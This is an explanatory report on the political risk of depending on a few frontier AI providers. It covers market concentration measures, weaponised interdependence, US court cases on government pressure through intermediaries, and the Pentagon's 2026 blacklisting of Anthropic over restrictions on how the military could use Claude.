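# Political risk from society's dependence on a few AI providers

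## How AI models reach their users and how few suppliers there are

Political concentration risk is the risk that a government gains power over many people and organisations because they depend on a few suppliers that it can pressure. Pipelines and payment networks have long raised the same worry. In artificial intelligence, the suppliers are the companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Models at or near the highest capability available at a given time are called frontier models. A handful of companies build them, almost all in the United States and China.

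A great deal of ordinary work now uses those companies' AI. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). ChatGPT had over a billion monthly users, according to Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, the maker of Claude, estimates in its annual market report, *2026* (2026), that companies spent $177 billion on deploying AI in 2026, more than four times the previous year's total.

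### From the user's software to the model and back

A trained model consists of weights, numbers set during training that shape everything the model produces. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a survey of government AI projects by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights, so everyone else can use the model only as a service. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) stresses that other people can then run and adapt the model on their own machines without continuing to rely on a central supplier.

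A provider is a company that develops a model and serves it to others. A downstream user is a person, firm or public body whose work relies on a provider's model, either directly or through somebody else's product. Take a clinic whose records software drafts letters to patients. The clinic bought the software from a small vendor and may have no idea which model writes the letters, but it is a downstream user all the same. When a doctor asks for a letter, roughly this happens:

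1. The vendor's software packs the notes and an instruction into a request, adds the name of a model and a secret key that identifies the vendor's account, and sends it to an API, the interface through which software reaches a model on someone else's servers. The vendor can end the service here by dropping the feature. A network operator can block the address.
2. The request arrives at the provider's own API or at a cloud platform's. Whoever runs this entrance checks the key, the payment and often the customer's country, and can turn the request away on any of those grounds.
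3. Filters examine the request for signs of harmful use. The provider usually sets these safeguards, and it can refuse one request, suspend an account or bar a whole class of customers.
4. Computers in a data centre run the request through the weights and produce the letter. The provider can withdraw the model altogether, and the owner of the computers can cut off the provider.
5. The letter travels back by the same route, often past another filter, and the companies along the way may keep a copy.

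AI providers often rent computers from other companies. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic has also agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, a direct competitor that now belongs to SpaceX. The large cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own APIs. When a customer uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but has no operational control over the machines, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

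If the clinic ran an open-weight model on its own computer on site, nobody outside the clinic could refuse the request, but a cloud company could if the clinic ran the model on a rented server.

### The chain from state to provider to user

The political risk comes from three connected relationships. A state has power over a provider because the company's offices, staff, servers, licences or largest contracts are within its reach. The provider controls the service because the model weights sit on machines it runs or rents. Users depend on the service because their work would stop or suffer without it. A state can therefore affect users by putting pressure on the provider, without contacting them or even knowing who they are. It can have a service withdrawn, as the United States did in June 2026, when its order to Anthropic led the company to switch off two models worldwide. It can also change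 what a model does or obtain what users have typed into it.

A state has little leverage over AI users if the provider is outside its jurisdiction, if users already hold the model weights, or if they can switch to an equally good model the same day. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call the United States and China the "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". But people in producer states depend on the same providers, so their own governments can use the same leverage over them.

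To the clinic, an ordinary outage looks the same as a withdrawal under legal order, because the letters stop either way, but the remedy is different. When servers fail, the provider wants to restore them and has engineers who can. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a withdrawal under legal order is not the provider's failure, and the provider cannot repair it. They add that the usual business continuity plans had not covered this case. A fault at OpenAI also usually has little effect on whether Anthropic's service works that day, whereas one government can send the same order to both. Woodward and Rogoyski note a commercial danger too, which is that the leading developers have borrowed and raised money far ahead of their earnings, and a loss of confidence among investors could disrupt a service with no government involved.

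A company abusing its position for its own profit is a separate problem from a state putting pressure on it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes firms that are at once landlord, model developer, investor and rival to their own customers. Such a firm can shut competitors out of the market (foreclosure) or make it too expensive for customers to leave (lock-in). A competition authority can act against this kind of abuse. When a state applies pressure, the company may be acting unwillingly, and the authorities that would normally restrain it belong to that state. Lock-in also makes the political risk worse, because customers who cannot leave a company stay within reach of its government.

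### Measuring concentration by firm and by country

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. They square each supplier's percentage share of the market and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce that score, which is easier to picture than the score itself.

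Suppose five firms hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250, the same as for 4.4 equal firms. If the first four firms are in one country and the fifth is in another, the country shares are 90 and 10 per cent, and the index by country is 8,100 + 100 = 8,200, the same as for 1.2 equal countries. Buyers in this market have a reasonable choice of suppliers, but the first country has something close to a monopoly.

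Grouping firms by country raises the index by 5,950 points because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, so every pair of firms under the same government adds twice the product of their shares. Grouping can therefore raise the index but never lower it. The index can also be read as a probability. For two requests picked at random from this market, the chance that the same firm serves both is 22.5 per cent, and the chance that both are served by firms under the same government is 82 per cent.

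The country index overstates a government's political leverage by treating it as able to command every firm in its country immediately and equally, when firms can sue, stall or negotiate. It also understates American leverage by counting a French model as French even when it runs on an American cloud company's servers, where a US order could shut it off.

### Shares of use, of leading models and of computing power

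There is no agreed measure of AI use, and the estimates conflict. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, surveyed companies in mid-2025 and put Anthropic at 32 per cent of their AI use, OpenAI at 25, Google at 20, Meta at 9 and the Chinese firm DeepSeek at 1. The survey behind *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the rival venture capital firm a16z, put OpenAI first, with about 56 per cent of companies' AI spending. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which uses transaction data from the corporate payments company Ramp, reports that 43.8 per cent of US businesses paid Anthropic in August 2026, more than paid OpenAI. These figures can differ because they measure use, spending and the number of paying customers respectively, and Ramp's data count a business that pays two providers as a customer of both.

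Estimates of consumer market share depend even more on the method. The firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81 per cent of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). Three months earlier, Hale had reported that ChatGPT's share had fallen below half for the first time. A swing that large in one summer is implausible, so the two counts almost certainly cover different things.

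Revenue gives a firmer ranking. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) extrapolates from recent months to estimate annualized revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic by the end of July and over $40 billion for OpenAI in August. It cites an estimate of about $175 billion in June for the entire generative AI industry, and identifies no other dedicated model developer above $1 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's lead because, when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share.

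The best evidence against American dominance comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. The share of Chinese models there rose from about 20 per cent in June 2025 to 48 per cent a year later, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic?*. Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* puts DeepSeek alone at 17.6 per cent, against 15.4 for Anthropic. But OpenRouter's users are developers looking for low prices, and Wing cautions that far more traffic goes through the providers' own apps. China's six leading AI companies also earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

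Companies in the United States and China make virtually all of the world's top-ranked AI models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the August 2026 update to the Center for a New American Security's index of government AI projects. That judgement rests on a public leaderboard from July 2026. In 2025, the United States produced 50 leading models, China 30 and South Korea 5, according to figures that BestHub's *2026 AI Index* takes from Stanford University's annual report.

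CNAS also reports that 90 per cent of frontier computing power is in the United States and China, based on Epoch AI data from June 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that, since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. The Chinese figure is less certain because smugglers bring in chips that records may miss. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors, roughly a third of China's total computing power, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

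Ownership matters as well as location, because a government can also put pressure on the owner of a data centre abroad. Epoch AI calculated from chip sales that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The list of companies that use the chips is also short. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025, again in H100 equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceX's. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million.

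The table shows the Herfindahl index calculated from these figures. Where a source leaves part of the market unassigned, the table gives a range. The low end is the index if many tiny suppliers split the remainder, and the high end is the index if all of it belongs to whichever single firm or country would raise the index most.

| What the shares measure | Index by firm | Equal firms | Index by country | Equal countries |
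|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2,250 | 4.4 | 8,200 | 1.2 |
| Companies' use of models, mid-2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 2,130–2,300 | 4.3–4.7 | 7,400–9,800 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Chatbot sessions, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | at least 6,560 | at most 1.5 | – | – |
| Computing power of five leading developers, December 2025 (Epoch AI) | 2,220 | 4.5 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Location of AI computing power since 2022 (Epoch AI) | – | – | 5,280–5,610 | 1.8–1.9 |

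The five developers hold 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10 per cent of their combined computing power. These shares are almost the same as those in the invented example, but here all five firms are American. Epoch AI chose these five and left out the Chinese developers, which partly explains the maximum concentration score by country. The other rows do not have this problem. Depending on the measure, the number of equal firms ranges from about 1.5 to 4.7, but the number of equal countries stays below two. Even on OpenRouter, the number of equal countries is about two if most of the non-Chinese traffic is American.

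### Why so few companies supply frontier models

There are few suppliers mainly because AI models are expensive to develop and the money must be spent early. Marciniak notes that a developer pays for chips, data, staff and electricity before it knows whether the model will sell, and then pays again for the next one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of developing leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Few firms can match this spending. In 2025 Anthropic's computing bill was more than ten times the combined bill of MiniMax and Zhipu, two well-known Chinese developers, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

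Better models also bring in revenue that buys the computing power to make still better models, according to You and Bye. A newcomer has to borrow money to enter this loop. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* compared the accounts of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and found that each was spending two to three times its revenue, with more than half of that spending on computing.

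Access to AI chips depends on more than money. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia designs the chips that supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. American export controls largely determine who may buy them. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main alternative, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and says the controls limit Huawei's most important routes to growth. The American government therefore gains leverage from a concentration by country that it helped create.

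AI providers also need large amounts of electricity. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the year's spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at some $670 billion, about 2 per cent of the country's output, and warns that grid capacity, permits and local opposition are becoming tighter limits. A company that already has a site, a grid connection and a place in the queue for chips has an advantage that a rival cannot match quickly at any price.

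Skilled staff are so scarce that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered enormous pay to researchers he hoped to hire and hand-delivered soup to them. Marciniak also cites the ties between layers of the industry. A company with its own cloud platform can reserve scarce processors for itself, spread its fixed costs over many services and build its model into software that customers already use.

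According to Marciniak, falling costs for running models, smaller models, open weights and rented cloud capacity all let more firms compete, but they leave the dependence on advanced chips and large clouds in place. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which leaves room for others, though Epoch AI doubts that this will last. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent. In a deliberately simple projection, in which they start at 20 per cent and their computing power keeps growing a third faster than the world's, they would hold about 80 per cent within five years.

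## Why a few companies give a state leverage over many users

A concentrated industry gives a government leverage only if the government can use a company's central position to pressure the people who rely on that company. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explained how governments had already done this with bank payments and the internet. They use the term for a state coercing others through an economic network they all use. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it more broadly, as an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over the others.

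### Hubs, chokepoints and panopticons

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Most nodes have few ties, but a hub has so many that much of the traffic has to pass through it. Hubs can form without anyone planning them, because newcomers tend to connect to well-connected nodes and because a payment or messaging service becomes more useful to each member as others join. Leaving a hub is hard because a member who moves to a rival gains little unless many others move too.

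An older school of thought, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected this lopsidedness to fade as global networks grew. It also held that mutual dependence gives states reason to avoid coercion, because both sides would suffer. Farrell and Newman argue that the most important networks have instead become more centralised, with most of their hubs in rich countries, above all the United States.

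A state with authority over a hub can cut an adversary off from it or punish the adversary for using it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could observe everyone else. People notice at once when they lose access, but surveillance can continue for years without their knowledge. Neither practice is new. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on and planned to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany responded by working on wireless.

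Besides physical or legal authority over the hub, the state needs domestic institutions that let it act, such as a suitable law and an agency that can enforce it, and it must not face strong opposition at home. The European Union has authority over important hubs, but its financial regulation is fragmented and it has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. Where hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

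### How SWIFT became a weapon

SWIFT is a cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a single New York bank. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

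The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, asked for access to SWIFT's records in 1992. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was like a telephone operator and that investigators should go to the banks. It resisted government pressure for most of the decade. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could lawfully subpoena SWIFT. A subpoena was especially hard for SWIFT to resist because it kept a copy of its records in a data centre in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly searched the data for terrorist financing. When European politicians later objected on civil liberties grounds, the US government sent its most senior officials to defend the programme, and most European governments quietly accepted it as long as they received some of the intelligence.

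In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted a text that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. The EU, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, banned SWIFT from serving those banks the next month, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's foreign minister later made ending the ban a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and the 2015 agreement included it. In 2018 the United States left that agreement and threatened to restore the restrictions. This time the EU objected, but SWIFT still removed major Iranian banks, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

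The 2018 episode is the harder test of the theory because Farrell and Newman had reasoned that the United States might struggle to act alone, since SWIFT is based mainly in Europe. SWIFT gave in to the United States despite its own government's objections, which suggests that a state's ability to hurt a company can matter more than where the company is based. But Farrell and Newman call their histories a "plausibility probe", and they selected cases in which the hubs were already important. The histories show that states can use hubs in this way, but not how often such attempts fail.

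### Where AI models fit the theory and where they do not

An AI model is a product that lacks much of what makes SWIFT a hub. A bank needs SWIFT because the banks it deals with use it. A clinic that uses Claude to draft letters does not need its patients or suppliers to use Claude, and it can change models without asking them. Farrell and Newman say their theory does not cover goods that many suppliers sell without any network infrastructure, and they point out that the oil market is too diverse to have a single point of control. If a dozen companies in a dozen countries sold equally good models, the AI market would resemble the oil market in this respect.

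With two producer states, AI is closer to the older idea of bilateral dependence, in which a country relies on another's goods and has no substitute. Farrell and Newman treat that as a separate source of power, but their theory still applies to AI in important respects. They list economies of scale, alongside network effects, as a reason a few companies come to dominate, and the cost of frontier models creates very large economies of scale. Most customers also reach the models through cloud computing, which they counted as a hub in 2019, citing an estimate that 70 per cent of the world's web traffic passed through Northern Virginia.

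The panopticon effect fits AI best. A payment message contains little more than who is paying whom and how much, while a request to a model may contain a patient's notes, a draft contract or unreleased software. The provider ordinarily has to process the request in readable form.

The chokepoint effect is weaker because customers can switch providers and nobody can recall weights that customers have downloaded. A provider's lead may not last either. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, according to which the leading laboratories had "no moat", meaning nothing fundamental prevented one from overtaking another. But the US government still has leverage over customers who switch from one American provider to another.

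AI also gives states a form of influence that the theory doesn't cover. SWIFT passes on instructions that banks write, but an AI model writes its own answers. A government with power over a provider could therefore change what users receive without cutting them off or reading their messages.

In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States lacked the domestic institutions to make internet companies cut off foreigners. The United States later found such an institution for AI in export licensing, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026.

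### Pressure through intermediaries

It is easier for a state to pressure a company than to pursue its customers. One subpoena to SWIFT gave the US Treasury information it would otherwise have had to request from thousands of banks in many jurisdictions. Pressuring a company can also let officials get around the law. An American official may not ban a lawful book or punish an organisation for its opinions, but can hint to a distributor or an insurer that its own business will suffer.

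The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on this practice in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which notified book distributors of publications it considered objectionable for people under 18. The notices asked for cooperation and usually reminded the distributor that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of them. A police officer usually visited soon after a notice arrived to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed publications, collected unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers.

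The commission could not ban or seize anything, and Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring it. Rhode Island argued that the notices were just legal advice. The Court disagreed, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". It held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship, imposed without a prior hearing or review by a judge. The state's lawyer conceded that several of the listed books were not legally obscene.

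The publishers brought the case, although the commission had written only to distributors. The Court reasoned that publishers should be able to sue because a distributor that loses a few titles seldom loses enough money to make a lawsuit worthwhile. If only distributors could sue, many violations would go unchallenged. An AI provider is in a similar position when an official asks it to drop one kind of answer or one small group of customers.

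The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo was New York's chief regulator of insurers and banks. According to the NRA, a gun-rights organisation, she told the insurance market Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their ties to such groups. The justices held unanimously that an official violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by coercing a private company into punishing or suppressing speech on the official's behalf. A plaintiff must describe conduct that, in context, the company could reasonably understand as a threat of government action. Courts consider the official's powers, what the official wrote or said, and how the company reacted. Lloyd's reaction counted whether Vullo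 had threatened it or offered it an inducement. It also made no difference that some of the NRA's insurance was illegal.

The Court had to assume the NRA's account was true because the case had not reached the evidence stage. In a statement that the ABA Journal printed, Vullo's lawyer called the allegations about the Lloyd's meetings false and said Vullo had simply enforced insurance law against companies that admitted breaking it.

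The NRA established the principle but won no damages from Vullo. In July 2025 an appeals court gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless the law was already clear. The judges relied on the "markedly attenuated link" between action against an insurer and the NRA's freedom of speech (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program*, 2025). The Supreme Court let that ruling stand in February 2026 (Foretek, *Supreme Court Won't Review NRA's Qualified Immunity Case*, 2026). The indirectness that makes this kind of pressure attractive to officials also helped protect Vullo from paying damages.

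In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided four weeks after the Vullo case, the difficulty was proof. Two states and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials for repeatedly urging Facebook, Twitter and other platforms to act against false claims about COVID-19 and elections. In one of the sharper messages, a White House official unhappy with Facebook wrote that colleagues were "considering our options on what to do about it". Lower courts found that officials had coerced the platforms and ordered the officials to stop.

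The Supreme Court threw out the order by six votes to three without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's posts on that topic, and they mostly could not. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts, had begun doing so before the disputed messages, and sometimes refused officials' requests. The plaintiffs also wanted protection against future restrictions, but the pressure had largely subsided by the time they sued. Even if officials had forced a policy on a platform, the platform would remain free to keep it.

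An AI user would find the same test harder to meet. A deleted post has a removal date and often a notice, but a user who gets a vaguer answer than they did last month has no obvious event to point to. The cause might be a government request, the company's own policy, a new version of the model or chance. The company knows more, but it may not want to accuse its regulator. The cases also concern speech, so a customer who loses access to a model on stated national security grounds would probably need a different legal argument.

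Officials have kept making such remarks in public. According to the National Constitution Center's *How the Supreme Court ruled on press censorship cases*, the head of the US broadcasting regulator criticised the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said the agency could act against ABC, which produces his show. Critics then cited the Vullo standard.

### How the number of providers affects the odds of refusal

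Users are safer if at least one good provider refuses a government's demand, because they can move to it. The refusal may also bring the demand before a court. Suppose each provider refuses with probability r, and none is influenced by the others. The chance that at least one of n providers refuses is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If three providers each independently refuse a state's demand with probability r = 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability that all three comply is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so at least one refuses 49 per cent of the time. With ten providers, the chance of at least one refusal is 89 per cent.

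In practice, companies under the same government face the same threat, so they tend to give in together. Suppose the government is serious half the time, and every company then complies. The other half of the time it is bluffing, and each company independently refuses with probability 0.4. Each company still refuses one demand in five on average, but the chance that at least one refuses falls to 39 per cent with three companies and 50 per cent with ten. Adding more companies cannot raise it above 50 per cent, because they all comply when the government is serious, which is when users most need one to refuse.

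The experience of the National Rifle Association (NRA) gives some support to this. Its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) recounts that Lockton, Chubb and Lloyd's, which had brokered or underwritten insurance for NRA members, all cut ties, and that the NRA's own corporate insurer refused to renew its cover at any price. The fact that all four companies complied proves little, because even if each decided independently and had a one-in-five chance of refusing, all four would comply 41 per cent of the time. The reasons given in the petition are more informative. Lockton feared losing its licence in New York, and the corporate insurer cited possible reprisals from regulators. But these are one party's untested allegations.

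Competition can make refusal rarer still, because a company that complies may win the customers and contracts that a refuser loses. Similarly, *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a June 2026 essay in Just Security, suggests that leading companies have reason to cooperate with the White House's voluntary arrangements for AI developers because these can make them "trusted partners" of the state and help keep smaller competitors out. The motive is plausible, but the essay infers it from the companies' interests and public statements. Competition could cancel out the benefit of having more providers. If it lowered each company's chance of refusing from 20 per cent to about 6.5 per cent, ten companies would be no more likely than three to include one that refuses.

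The government can also punish a company that refuses, as the Pentagon did when it blacklisted Anthropic. The table shows the chance that users still have access to at least one company that refused if the government shuts out half of those that do.

| Assumption | 1 provider | 3 providers | 5 providers | 10 providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| Shared threat | 20% | 39% | 46% | 50% |
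| Independent decisions, half of refusers shut out | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| Shared threat, half of refusers shut out | 10% | 24% | 34% | 45% |

Under the last assumption, ten providers protect users slightly less well than three did under the first. Providers in different countries are closer to independent, because a threat from the US government has less effect on a company with no American staff, servers or customers.

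Having many providers can even help a government that needs only one of them to agree, such as one that wants a model for its own use. If three companies each have a 20 per cent chance of refusing and decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is less than 1 per cent.

### Whether a state would harm its own exporters

A government that cuts off foreign customers damages its own companies, which might deter it from doing so. The history of the internet offers some support for this. Farrell and Newman found that the United States had rarely tried to use its internet companies as a chokepoint, partly because it saw their global dominance as a national advantage. Successive administrations promoted an open internet, and Washington exempted some technology from its sanctions on Iran. When an American official asked Twitter to postpone maintenance during the 2009 protests in Iran, the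 request caused controversy, and the government did not publicly repeat it.

That restraint did not extend to surveillance. Under the PRISM programme, the government could compel technology companies to hand over foreigners' data, and it tapped cables and exchange points. "This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, which ran the surveillance. Secrecy kept commercial losses low until the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programmes in 2013.

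The American decision not to cut off foreign users depended on policy and weak legal powers, and both can change. The June 2026 order is the clearest evidence against the objection, because it disrupted one of the country's leading AI exporters. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

A government may also cost its country little by hurting one exporter. If Anthropic's foreign customers move to OpenAI or Google, Anthropic loses revenue but the United States keeps most of the trade. A threat costs even less, since a company that gives in quietly may lose no customers. Carrying out the threat costs the country more if customers have good foreign alternatives, and open-weight Chinese models already provide some.

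The larger commercial cost comes later, when customers build alternatives. Europe built Galileo to avoid relying on America's GPS satellites. An American ban on supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE appears to have pushed China to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. In 2014 Vladimir Putin said of American sanctions that "our American friends are quite simply cutting the branch they are sitting on". Farrell and Newman think American power over networks is most at risk from allies, who use these networks far more than China or Russia do and could more credibly set up their own. After the dispute over SWIFT in 2018, Germany's foreign minister called for European payment channels independent of the United States. Farrell and Newman doubted that the EU could build the necessary institutions because of its internal divisions and American pressure on individual member states.

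## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

A government can also put pressure on an AI provider as its customer. Any customer can threaten to stop buying, but the US government buys from so many companies that it can require them to drop a supplier if they want its business. The supplier can then lose customers that had no complaint about it, and far more money than the government paid it.

In 2026 the Pentagon used this power against Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, but she based her account mainly on facts that neither side disputed.

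### The contract and the two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which software attacks people without a human making the decision.

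Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. Once Claude Gov was running on military systems, the company could not see what users typed, change the model or shut it down.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

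Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

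At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

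Agencies began to comply that day. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI service for the government, suspended all Anthropic models, and the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude. Over the following days the Department of Homeland Security prepared to block Anthropic's tools with firewalls, and the agency that manages America's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

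### What the designation does

Hegseth signed two designations on 3 March, one under a 2011 law and the other under a 2018 law. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the 2011 law protects the defence industry's supply chain, while the 2018 law applies to purchasing across the federal government.

| | 2011 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | A supplier may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
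| Where a company can challenge it | Federal trial court | Directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful (California, 27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026) |

A designation under the 2011 law bars Anthropic from supplying national security systems, either directly or as a subcontractor, so it also affects companies that had no part in the dispute. For example, a software firm that sells the army an intelligence tool using Claude to summarise reports would have to replace Claude or lose the work, even if it has no objection to Anthropic's terms and the army likes the tool. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and told it to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defence companies.

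Hegseth's post went much further. Under the 2011 law, the Pentagon cannot stop a defence company from using Claude in its payroll department or in products for civilian customers, and it has no authority over other agencies' purchases. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised a ban on all commercial activity. But Hegseth did not withdraw the post, and Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce it informally by giving no more work to companies that ignored it. Several law firms had already advised defence contractors to reconsider their ties to Anthropic.

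### The government's case

Trump made the government's central argument when he wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the officials he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president but not a technology company's chief executive. The Pentagon was also asking only for lawful uses, so Congress and the courts would still have set the limits.

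The Pentagon's practical argument is that a military relying on a few AI companies is exposed to them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, made this argument in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. The Pentagon would then be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". In later declarations he gave two reasons for his distrust. He wrote that Anthropic had said at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

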